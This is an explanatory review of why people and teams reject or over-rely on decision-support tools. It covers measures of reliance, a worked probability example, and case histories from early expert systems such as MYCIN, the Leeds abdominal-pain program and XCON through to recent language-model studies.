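# Why teams reject or over-rely on AI decision-support tools

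## What it means to reject or over-rely on machine advice in a team

A decision-support tool is software that recommends, predicts or warns while a person keeps the final decision. The expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s applied rules and facts that their builders had collected from human experts, while the newest tools are built on large language models. People often leave a tool's advice unused or follow it when it is wrong, and both can happen with the same tool. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that, in a London trial of an AI-enabled stethoscope, 70% of the GP practices that received the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated fictitious patients, some of whom an AI had wrongly labelled highly sensitive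 to a drug. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of those patients and 56% of the others, although the recoveries shown on screen indicated that it worked equally well in both groups.

People rarely make these decisions in isolation. Juries and admissions committees decide jointly, while a GP decides alone but works in a practice whose partners, software and rules shape the choice. The term *group setting* covers both cases.

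### Disuse, override and under-reliance

The word "rejection" can refer to three behaviours. *Disuse* means not opening or consulting an available tool. *Override* means seeing the tool's advice or alert and deciding against it. *Under-reliance* means deciding against advice that was correct. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists looking for cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet, disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

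Under-reliance is by definition a mistake, but overriding a tool or leaving it unused may not be. A nurse who dismisses a false alarm has overridden the tool and done well. An observer can't learn from disuse how people judge particular advice, because they never saw any. Disuse still greatly affects whether a tool helps. Trials usually compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool (an *intention-to-treat analysis*), so a good device that goes unused can show no benefit.

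*Over-reliance*, the opposite error, is following advice that is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that good outcomes require avoiding both errors. A team that avoids over-reliance by ignoring the tool gets no benefit from it.

All of these terms describe conduct, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best course. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. A questionnaire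 about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

### How researchers measure reliance

The two errors are shares of the advice given:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice refused ÷ all correct advice

How often people follow a tool does not determine how often they accept its bad advice or reject its good advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten yes-or-no decisions and a tool that is right on seven. Someone who always follows the tool gets seven right, and someone who always overrides it gets three. Someone who follows it seven times can get as many as ten right, if the three overrides fall on the three bad recommendations, or as few as four, if they all fall on good ones.

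A subtler problem arises when the person and the machine agree. A doctor who would have reached the wrong answer alone, and then sees the machine give the same wrong answer, was not misled by it. Schemmer and colleagues address this with the *judge-advisor* design from research on human advice, in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. They then drop every case in which the first answer matched the advice. From the remaining cases, they calculate how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they kept a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice.

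Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured these rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model assistant. They adopted correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64.3%), and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (64.6%). They gave up a correct answer more often when they judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong one, doing so in 15 of 23 cases (65.2%).

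In the same data, the rate of over-reliance depends heavily on the denominator. Of the 521 answers that the physicians initially had right, 23 (4.4%) ended up wrong. In the 48 of those cases where CORA was wrong, the physicians abandoned their correct answer 17 times (35.4%). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were initially correct, which should be compared with the 4.4% rather than the 35.4%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define both errors using a third denominator, all the decisions on which person and machine initially disagreed.

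Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues object to the two-step design because in many workplaces nobody forms an independent answer before seeing the tool's output, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The rate of "holding firm" in the laboratory may therefore be partly a result of asking participants for an answer first.

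All of these measures also assume that the right answer is known. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance at 15.6% against the original labels of 50 images and 7.8% against an independent standard set by radiologists. Part of that drop comes from leaving out ambiguous images, since the lower rate covers only 27 clear cases. Still, some of the over-reliance reported in published studies may reflect disagreement about the correct label.

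For numerical estimates, such as a patient's percentage risk, researchers use the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first says 40%, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 46% has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. Zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it outright. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical mean in studies that measure this weight at 0.3, so people usually favour their own view. The mean can hide what individuals do. Someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it outright the other three also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, GPs gave an algorithm an average weight of 0.54, among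 the highest on record, but 29% of their responses ignored it completely. Love and colleagues found mostly genuine averaging among 89 people doing a far simpler task, estimating the proportions of two colours. The weight measures only how much influence the advice had, not whether it deserved that influence.

### Three colleagues and a machine

A small calculation shows how much a team can gain from a tool. Three colleagues face a yes-or-no question for which each answer is correct half the time. Each colleague is right 60% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and all four err independently.

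Without the tool, the three colleagues decide by majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A team that always copies the tool is right 70% of the time. A team that follows the tool unless all three colleagues disagree with it is right 72% of the time. This is the probability that the tool and at least one colleague are right, 0.7 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.6552, plus the probability that the tool is wrong and all three colleagues are right, 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.0648.

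No other rule for combining these four answers does better. The odds that a colleague is right are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the odds that the tool is right are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. When the colleagues split two to one against the tool, two of their votes cancel, leaving odds of 1.5 against the tool's 2.33, so the tool's answer is more likely to be right. When all three colleagues disagree with the tool, their combined odds are 1.5³ = 3.375, so their answer is more likely to be right, though not by much.

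The gain is so small because the three colleagues unite against the tool in only about 11 decisions out of 100. They are right in about 6.5 of those and wrong in about 4.5, so overruling the tool adds two correct decisions. The team also gains from combining its judgment with the tool's only within a narrow range of tool accuracy. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the best rule makes the team right 64.8% of the time, exactly what the colleagues achieve without it. If the tool is right more than 77.1% of the time, it is more likely to be right than even three colleagues who all disagree with it, so the team does best by always following the tool.

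The two-point gain disappears if the colleagues see the tool's answer before forming their own and all copy it. *Anchoring* is the pull of the first answer one sees. If all three copy, they never unite against the tool, and the team is back at 70%. Partial copying does nearly as much damage, because all three must dissent at once. If each colleague copies on a random half of occasions, the gain shrinks to an eighth, or a quarter of a percentage point. If one colleague always copies, there is no gain. The meeting may still feel reassuring because all four answers match, even though they carry no more information than the tool's answer alone.

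Run the standard measures over the three rules, and the results are odd:

| Rule | Decisions right | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, tool unseen | 64.8% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Copy the tool | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the tool unless all three disagree | 72.0% | 78.4% | 6.4% |

The voters in the top row never saw the tool, yet they "follow" 35.2% of its wrong advice by coincidence. Schemmer and colleagues set out to remove this problem of coincidental agreement. In the bottom row, even the best possible team goes along with more than three-quarters of the tool's errors, so by the usual definition it over-relies badly.

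Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base their argument on contradictory experimental findings. Experimenters find that a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have relied on it more, but they also find that most of the errors came from accepting its bad advice. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition judges people's reliance by how the case turned out, when people could act only on the probability that the AI was right. They propose measuring reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and comparing it with the share that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose on the same information.

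In the example, the majority and the tool disagree in 44% of cases, and the best rule sides with the tool in 75% of those. A team that always sides with the tool over-relies on it and scores two points below the best rule. A team that always sides with its own majority under-relies on the tool and scores 7.2 points below. A team that sides with the tool in 75% of disagreements but picks them at random relies on it at the right rate, yet scores 68.7%, less than the tool alone. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*, the loss from not knowing which cases to override, and separate it from *reliance loss*, the loss from overriding too often or too rarely. Telling staff how accurate a tool is may correct how often they rely on it, but it does not help them pick which cases to override.

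To pick the cases, a team needs to know more than how its members voted. Either the majority or the tool is right in 89.4% of cases, so a team that could always tell which would gain nearly 20 points over the tool instead of two. According to Schemmer and colleagues, whether people can tell depends on the kind of error the tool makes. If its errors are random, people should follow it always or never, depending on whether they or the tool is more accurate on average. If its errors are systematic (say, it fails on blurred scans), a person who spots the pattern can do better than by always or never following it. The example's assumption of independence is also generous, because colleagues who trained together tend to miss the same things, which makes their united dissent worth less than 3.375.

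### Five rival explanations

Researchers and practitioners give five main explanations for why people stray from appropriate reliance. More than one can apply at once, since the same doctor may be short of time and afraid of blame, but they lead to different remedies.

**The tool is poor, or its advice adds nothing.** On this view, people who ignore the tool are behaving sensibly. The measure that matters to someone receiving warnings is *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that turn out to be true. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) puts this value at about a third for the London stethoscope's warnings of suspected heart failure, so about two-thirds of the patients it flagged did not have the condition. Whether a third is bad depends on what follows a false alarm, here an extra blood test or scan and some worry. Accurate advice can also be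 useless if it arrives after the decision or repeats what everybody in the room knew. Those who hold this view expect use to rise when the tool improves, and they think over-reliance depends largely on how many errors the tool presents to people.

**Using the tool takes time.** The investigators in the stethoscope trial blame the clinic routine. Mihir Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that use declined in some practices because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and fitted badly with the electronic records. A GP can trust the accuracy figures and still not use the device when the waiting room is full. Time can also explain over-reliance, because checking advice takes time too. Raees and Papangelis describe experiments in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a correct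 answer, and accept the machine's answer when the stakes are low. If time is the cause, removing a login should change behaviour even though the advice stays the same.

**People misjudge machines.** Psychologists have named two opposite tendencies. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgement to a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Love and colleagues trace it to a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human who had made the same mistake. Defenders of this explanation hold that the errors persist even when the tool is good, people have enough time and nobody is watching. They need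 to explain when each tendency prevails, because a theory that predicts both too much and too little reliance can fit any result.

**Groups amplify or dampen individual error.** Discussion may draw out or silence the one member who noticed the flaw. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), people predicted reoffending alone or in a chatroom. In the chat logs, members used the AI's prediction as a reference point for their first opinions and as a tiebreaker when they could not agree. Both uses reduce the independence that the worked example depends on, though a tiebreaker at least comes after people have spoken. Under this explanation, the cause lies in the order of speaking and the mix of members, and a team should behave differently from the sum of its members tested one at a time.

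**Status and blame can make following or refusing advice the safer choice.** People may judge the advice accurately but act against that judgement because of what will happen to them if the decision goes wrong. If a doctor overrides a warning and the patient dies, the warning is on record, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice can point to the tool. In other workplaces, senior specialists may refuse advice because relying on software would make them look as if they need it. Vinas and colleagues suggest that deferring to an official-looking classification may have been a reasonable habit for the physicians they studied, since most doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason to challenge them. Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from plain bias, because a physician who believes the label and one who merely thinks it prudent to comply give the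 same drug to the same patient. An experimenter could tell the two apart by keeping the tool and its accuracy fixed and changing who will see the decision or who will answer for it.

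## Expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s: case histories and follow-up surveys

The oldest evidence on why organisations leave decision-support tools unused comes from expert systems. Most of it consists of case histories by the people who built the programs. They described the engineering in detail but wrote little about the doctors and engineers who would have taken the advice. In a few later surveys, researchers checked which systems had lasted.

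A rule-based expert system stored its knowledge as IF–THEN statements and applied them to the facts of a case. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give an example from R1, a program that completed customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Slightly simplified, the rule is: IF the current step is fitting modules into a backplane (the board they plug into), AND the program has chosen which module to try, THEN check the panel space for a multiplexer. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, explains that R1 worked forwards from the order to a complete configuration. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as tuberculous meningitis. It found the rules that could establish that conclusion and asked the doctor about their conditions, such as how long the patient had had a headache.

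### MYCIN

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten meningitis cases. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth prescription for each case.

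Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater judged it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
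|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist on a set of ten cases. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. A safer conclusion is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as they did.

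The raters also often disagreed with each other. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. On these cases, a specialist would have objected to MYCIN's advice about a third of the time, and to a Stanford colleague's advice more often. Because specialists disagreed this much, they would have overridden some of the program's advice however good it became.

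No doctor in this experiment received MYCIN's advice, and no hospital ever used the program routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why. MYCIN was fully operational, and its builders could have tried it on patients with little extra effort, but they held back because they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable". A doctor thinking of prescribing an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or an hour. Decades later, people still dropped tools because of added steps, as with the London stethoscope.

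Working backwards made the tedium worse. Because MYCIN controlled the conversation, a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. The builders chose this design to avoid making MYCIN interpret free text, which they expected it to do badly enough to annoy people. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an add-on that let doctors describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

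The builders also doubted that doctors wanted help. They had data showing a need for better antibiotic prescribing, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices. The meningitis cases suggest a reason. The doctors at the county hospital covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Doctors may see no need for a computer's help when their patients recover, even if they prescribed more drugs than necessary.

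Other causes were unrelated to doctors. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, and funders were reluctant to pay for extending a program that was already large and competent. The researchers had also lost enthusiasm and preferred to start afresh. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its advice outdated.

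Citing MYCIN as a tool that doctors rejected would therefore be wrong. Its builders predicted that doctors would reject it but never tested the prediction. In hindsight, they also had some reason to prefer an explanation that didn't fault the program's quality, although the blinded evaluation supports their view of its quality.

MYCIN's developers tested their ideas about convenience on its successor, ONCOCIN. From May 1981, ONCOCIN advised doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. These doctors already filled in a paper sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN put the same sheet on a screen and worked out its recommendation while they entered the data, which took five to seven minutes. They could fill in most items in any order or leave them blank.

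Real use still exposed problems that the designers had missed. ONCOCIN interrupted data entry with extra questions and required doctors to justify trivial dose changes, such as those caused by a different pill size. The team changed both. They also added a printed progress note, which immediately made the system more attractive because doctors no longer had to dictate one, though it did not change the quality of the advice.

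This is some of the best early evidence that how well a system fits doctors' work matters, because the same laboratory built both systems. The comparison isn't clean, though, because oncologists helped design ONCOCIN, a data manager was available in the clinic to help, and the treatment plans were complicated enough that doctors could use a reminder. The builders describe the result as limited integration and give no figures for how often doctors followed or changed the recommendations.

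### What physicians asked for

Throughout the 1970s, MYCIN's builders believed that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs mainly because those programs could not explain their advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, examined this belief by surveying 85 physicians who had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford and 61 others from the university's faculty and the surrounding community. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

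Physicians gave their highest score, 1.42, to a system's ability to explain its decisions, followed by being portable and available anywhere, at 1.14. Demanding little effort to learn or use came ninth, at 0.35. Physicians did not insist on perfection, and scored "should never make an error in treatment planning" at −0.25 and "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45. They were willing to consult a computer, but gave their lowest score, −0.80, to the proposal that such a system should become the standard for acceptable practice.

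Few of these physicians could have seen an algorithm fail, and almost half had no experience with computers, so their tolerance of error does not necessarily contradict algorithm aversion. Their forecasts about time call for the same caution. Of 17 possible effects of computer consultants, they rated a less efficient use of their time as the least likely, but the researchers who had shelved MYCIN at the same university expected the opposite. The high score for explanations shows that the physicians wanted them, but only later experiments could test whether explanations help people rely on the right advice.

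Some observers had suggested that doctors opposed computers because they feared for their jobs and prestige. Teach and Shortliffe also asked physicians about status and concluded that the results did not support this theory. On average, the physicians thought a threat to their self-image slightly unlikely (0.32 on a scale where positive numbers mean unlikely), though opinions varied widely (standard deviation 1.23). The effects they considered likely were more government control of their practice, blame from patients when treatment went wrong, and higher costs.

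The tutorial let the researchers test whether education would make doctors more accepting of computers. Afterwards, participants reported knowing far more about computing, and their demands rose from an average of 0.44 to 0.72. Their expectations and their acceptance of computer applications hardly changed. Only half of them completed the second questionnaire, and their acceptance had been high to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about sceptics. Sceptics were also harder to reach. Only 41% of the physicians approached outside the tutorial returned the questionnaire, and those who did had less favourable expectations than the people who had signed up.

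### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1 was a far more ambitious program than MYCIN, covering all of internal medicine. Miller (2010), one of its builders, recounts its development in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. The work began at the University of Pittsburgh in 1971, when Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving difficult cases, teamed up with the computer scientist Harry Pople.

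The program held a profile of each disease, with an average of 85 findings. Each finding had two ratings: how strongly it suggested the disease, from 0 to 5, and how often patients with the disease had it, from 1 to 5. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, fever scored 0 on the first because so many other illnesses cause it, and 4 on the second because most patients with the condition have it. Compiling one profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time reading, and the whole collection took about 50 person-years.

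*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 hard cases that Massachusetts General Hospital had published as teaching exercises. Miller recalls that the program performed impressively but had some clear weaknesses. It could not properly represent how severe a disease was, where in the body it was, or the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, for example, pain often starts around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours. INTERNIST-1 could record that the pain was acute, but not that it had moved.

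A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The clinician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, enter the ones that applied, and wait while the program worked through the possibilities. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program, and an account required support from a federal grant.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argue that early systems were poorly accepted partly because they were inconvenient, but also because their developers adopted an overambitious model of diagnostic support. Under this "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor enters the facts and waits for a diagnosis. Miller objects that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Clinicians may need help with one step, such as thinking of a rare disease or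 choosing the next test, and have no use for a machine that repeats the rest of their work.

The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on personal computers and used the same medical knowledge to answer narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and receive a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing, and what to check next. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the change as a move to a more interactive approach under the user's control.

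A doctor who proposes a diagnosis first keeps some of the independence that the three colleagues lost by copying their tool. Whether doctors made better decisions this way is a separate question. QMR was also much faster than INTERNIST-1 and ran on machines that ordinary clinics could buy, so even a surge in use might have been due to speed or availability rather than a dislike of oracles.

Neither QMR nor any competitor came to dominate. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, accepted that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but he called that fact misleading on its own because diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous.

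### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

The Leeds program is the best-measured case of the period, because its developers followed thousands of patients before and after hospitals received it. It helped junior doctors diagnose sudden abdominal pain, a common emergency in which missing appendicitis can be dangerous and operating unnecessarily also does harm. It was a statistical program without IF–THEN rules. It used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of seven diseases from the patient's history and examination, according to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the original work.

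Bayes' rule updates the odds of a disease according to how much more common each symptom is among people who have it. Suppose appendicitis and harmless pain are equally likely at first, and a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with harmless pain. A patient with the symptom is then three times as likely to have appendicitis as harmless pain, a probability of 75%. If the patient also has a second, independent symptom that is twice as common in appendicitis, the odds double to six to one, or about 86%. The Leeds program made this calculation using records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

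*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the program in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Operations that found nothing in need of emergency surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before removal fell by about half. Deaths also fell, but chance could easily explain the drop.

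Doctors received a structured form for recording symptoms along with the computer, and some also received feedback on their past diagnoses. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of these aids. Accuracy rose 11 percentage points with the form alone, from 45.7% to 56.7%. It was 64.8%, another 8 points higher, with both the form and the computer. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged 68% or higher. In a regression analysis, the forms and the computers contributed about equally.

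Part of the improvement may also reflect how the trial counted errors. Cases where the doctor wrote no diagnosis counted as wrong, and these fell from 14% of cases to 2%. Firm but wrong diagnoses also fell, so fewer blanks don't explain the whole gain. The trial mainly compared earlier and later patients in the same hospitals, so other changes over those years could have contributed.

Use of the system depended on research assistants. The trial encouraged doctors to get an immediate computer analysis for 7,757 patients. Doctors ran the program themselves for 3,451 of them (44.5%), research assistants ran it for another 2,298 (29.6%), and the rest got no immediate analysis. Yet nearly all the users who replied to a survey after the trial wanted the system to be more widely available, and only four disapproved of it on principle. Among those who replied, 30.3% said that it took too much time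 when they were busy.

*Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) describes how the program was introduced on a trial basis in seven health districts in north-west England in 1987. Despite good reports from elsewhere, only two districts were still using it for routine care after 12 months.

One explanation is that the computer itself contributed too little. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton's review from the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, noted that hospitals by then made little use of such programs. He accepted that patients had done better when hospitals introduced the package, but he gave much of the credit to structured data collection and some to feedback,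 and urged researchers to work on those instead.

The Scottish and English results can be reconciled. A program that is right 60% of the time can help a new doctor who is right 46% of the time, but it has little to offer a clinician who is right 65% of the time unless the clinician can tell which cases the program gets right. Adams and colleagues recommended the system for inexperienced doctors and said it was no substitute for a consultant's opinion. Even the Leeds researchers came to play down the calculations. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* argues that the benefit was "mostly due to the constant stimulus towards 'doing it right'". A hospital that kept the form and switched off the computer might therefore have lost only part of the benefit, although anyone judging the system by log-ins would have considered it a failure.

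### Expert systems in business

Companies bought expert systems in large numbers during the 1980s. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a 1987 catalogue of commercial systems to follow up on a large subset of them by telephone, gathering details on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

In Gill's analysis, managerial factors mattered most: users did not accept the system, the firm could not keep its developers, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed. The analysis suggests that the typical system had not failed technically or economically.

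This survey is the strongest evidence of the period against the view that tools go unused because they are poor. It starts from a list drawn up in advance, so it includes systems that later disappeared, which builders' memoirs tend to leave out. However, the list covered only systems that somebody thought worth including in 1987, so projects that had already failed on technical grounds are probably missing. Also, "lack of acceptance by users" describes the outcome as much as the cause. Users may have refused a system because it slowed them down, because it threatened their standing, or because they had noticed mistakes that the manager interviewed by telephone never heard about.

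Many expert systems never reached users. Shadbolt notes that four of six landmark systems, a group that includes MYCIN, stopped at the prototype stage. He contrasts them with the many small programs of fewer than 100 rules that companies were running on personal computers by 1987, typically to find faults in one piece of equipment. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney, 1997), a later survey of British organisations, found very little use of expert systems, and much of it in routine roles.

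The main exception was R1, which Digital renamed XCON. A VAX computer had roughly 90 components, and XCON worked out which ones a customer's order lacked and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, partly because conventional programs made it hard to see how one piece of knowledge affected another. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON configured more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems.

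Digital's expert system came close to cancellation three times. The name "expert system" led people at the company to expect a finished expert, and the 1980 prototype kept making mistakes. A procedure for correcting them saved the program. A group sorted every reported problem into faulty component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input or a misunderstanding by the person reporting it. Each kind of genuine fault had one person responsible for fixing it. Over more than 50 person-years of work, the program grew from about 700 rules to 3,500. Roughly half of the additions refined what it already did, and the rest extended it to other machines and to tasks such as laying out cables. Upkeep remained expensive, but Digital could afford it because customers paid only once their machines were working, and an order with a missing part delayed payment.

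The staff who had checked orders by hand also gained, because XCON took over the repetitive part of their work and left them the interesting problems. At Digital, the system's advice, the routine of the job and the interests of the firm and its employees all supported its use, so we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered most. The case is also limited as evidence because Bobrow and colleagues chose it as an example of success.

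Histories from a single company can show more of the mixture. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, look back at eight systems that they and their colleagues at Nokia developed from 1986 onwards. Five of them ran into instructive trouble:

| System | Purpose | What happened | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface survived | Ran on expensive workstations; hid details that users wanted; design rules were hard to update |
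| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Became a commercial product | Users mostly moved tasks by hand and made little use of automatic scheduling |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Remained in mainly experimental use until 1996 | Rules covered too few kinds of cable; users could not easily correct the results |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Handled several hundred deliveries until about 1997 | Some operations took half an hour; the business declined |
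| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | A Finnish bank used it in production | Several thousand rules were hard to check and update |

CabCon had two faults that made each other worse. Its automatic designs were often unsatisfactory, and users might have tolerated this if they could have adjusted them easily, but the program had no graphical interface and corrections were clumsy. Finding both faults would have required measuring the program's accuracy and watching people use it. RFT and Nokia Planner suggest that experienced users will keep a tool that helps them do the job themselves and stop using the part meant to do it for them, which is close to Miller's argument against the oracle.

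DXCON shows that a system can fall out of use for reasons unrelated to users' attitudes to its advice. Staff used it for years despite half-hour waits, and it ended when Nokia's business in fixed telephone exchanges declined.

Nurminen and colleagues describe the eight systems as successes, but they are judging their own work. They also summarise other researchers' surveys, whose findings conflict. Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson tested nine proposed conditions for success on 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them small programs written by a single developer. They found evidence for seven, including the importance of the problem and the involvement of users, but not for management support. Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successes with three failures and did list management support among the conditions. Perhaps management support is necessary for a system that crosses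 departments but not for a small program that an employee writes for their own department.

### How often each cause appears

None of these studies reliably measures how much each cause contributed, and several causes usually acted together, but the histories allow a rough ordering. Time demands and poor fit with the work were problems in all the main medical cases, MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds program. MYCIN, RFT, MATIAS and XCON were hard to maintain, and Gill found the same difficulty in firms that lost their developers. A loss of people, money or corporate interest contributed to the end of MYCIN and ended DXCON. Poor advice was the main complaint only about CabCon and, on Sutton's figures, the Leeds program when used by clinicians who already outperformed it.

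Poor accuracy may rank low as a reason for rejection partly because the programs' builders wrote the histories. A builder can report that the program worked but the clinic was too busy to use it, without casting doubt on the research. Blinded tests such as MYCIN's help guard against this bias, but they were rare. Sutton's results show how much a program's measured performance can differ when an outsider tests it in other hospitals.

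Incentives are the least documented cause. XCON's history shows what Digital and its staff gained from using it, but the medical accounts seldom record what a doctor stood to gain or lose by taking a computer's advice. The fears about blame and government control in Teach and Shortliffe's survey suggest that physicians had thought about it, but it is unknown whether those fears affected prescribing.

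### The thin record of over-reliance

People worried about over-reliance from the start. On average, the physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought it slightly unlikely that computer consultants would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaken judgement. Adams and colleagues discussed the danger that doctors would "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose the ability to decide for themselves. They concluded that this seemed not to have happened, as the few hostile doctors ignored the system and the rest appeared to use it responsibly.

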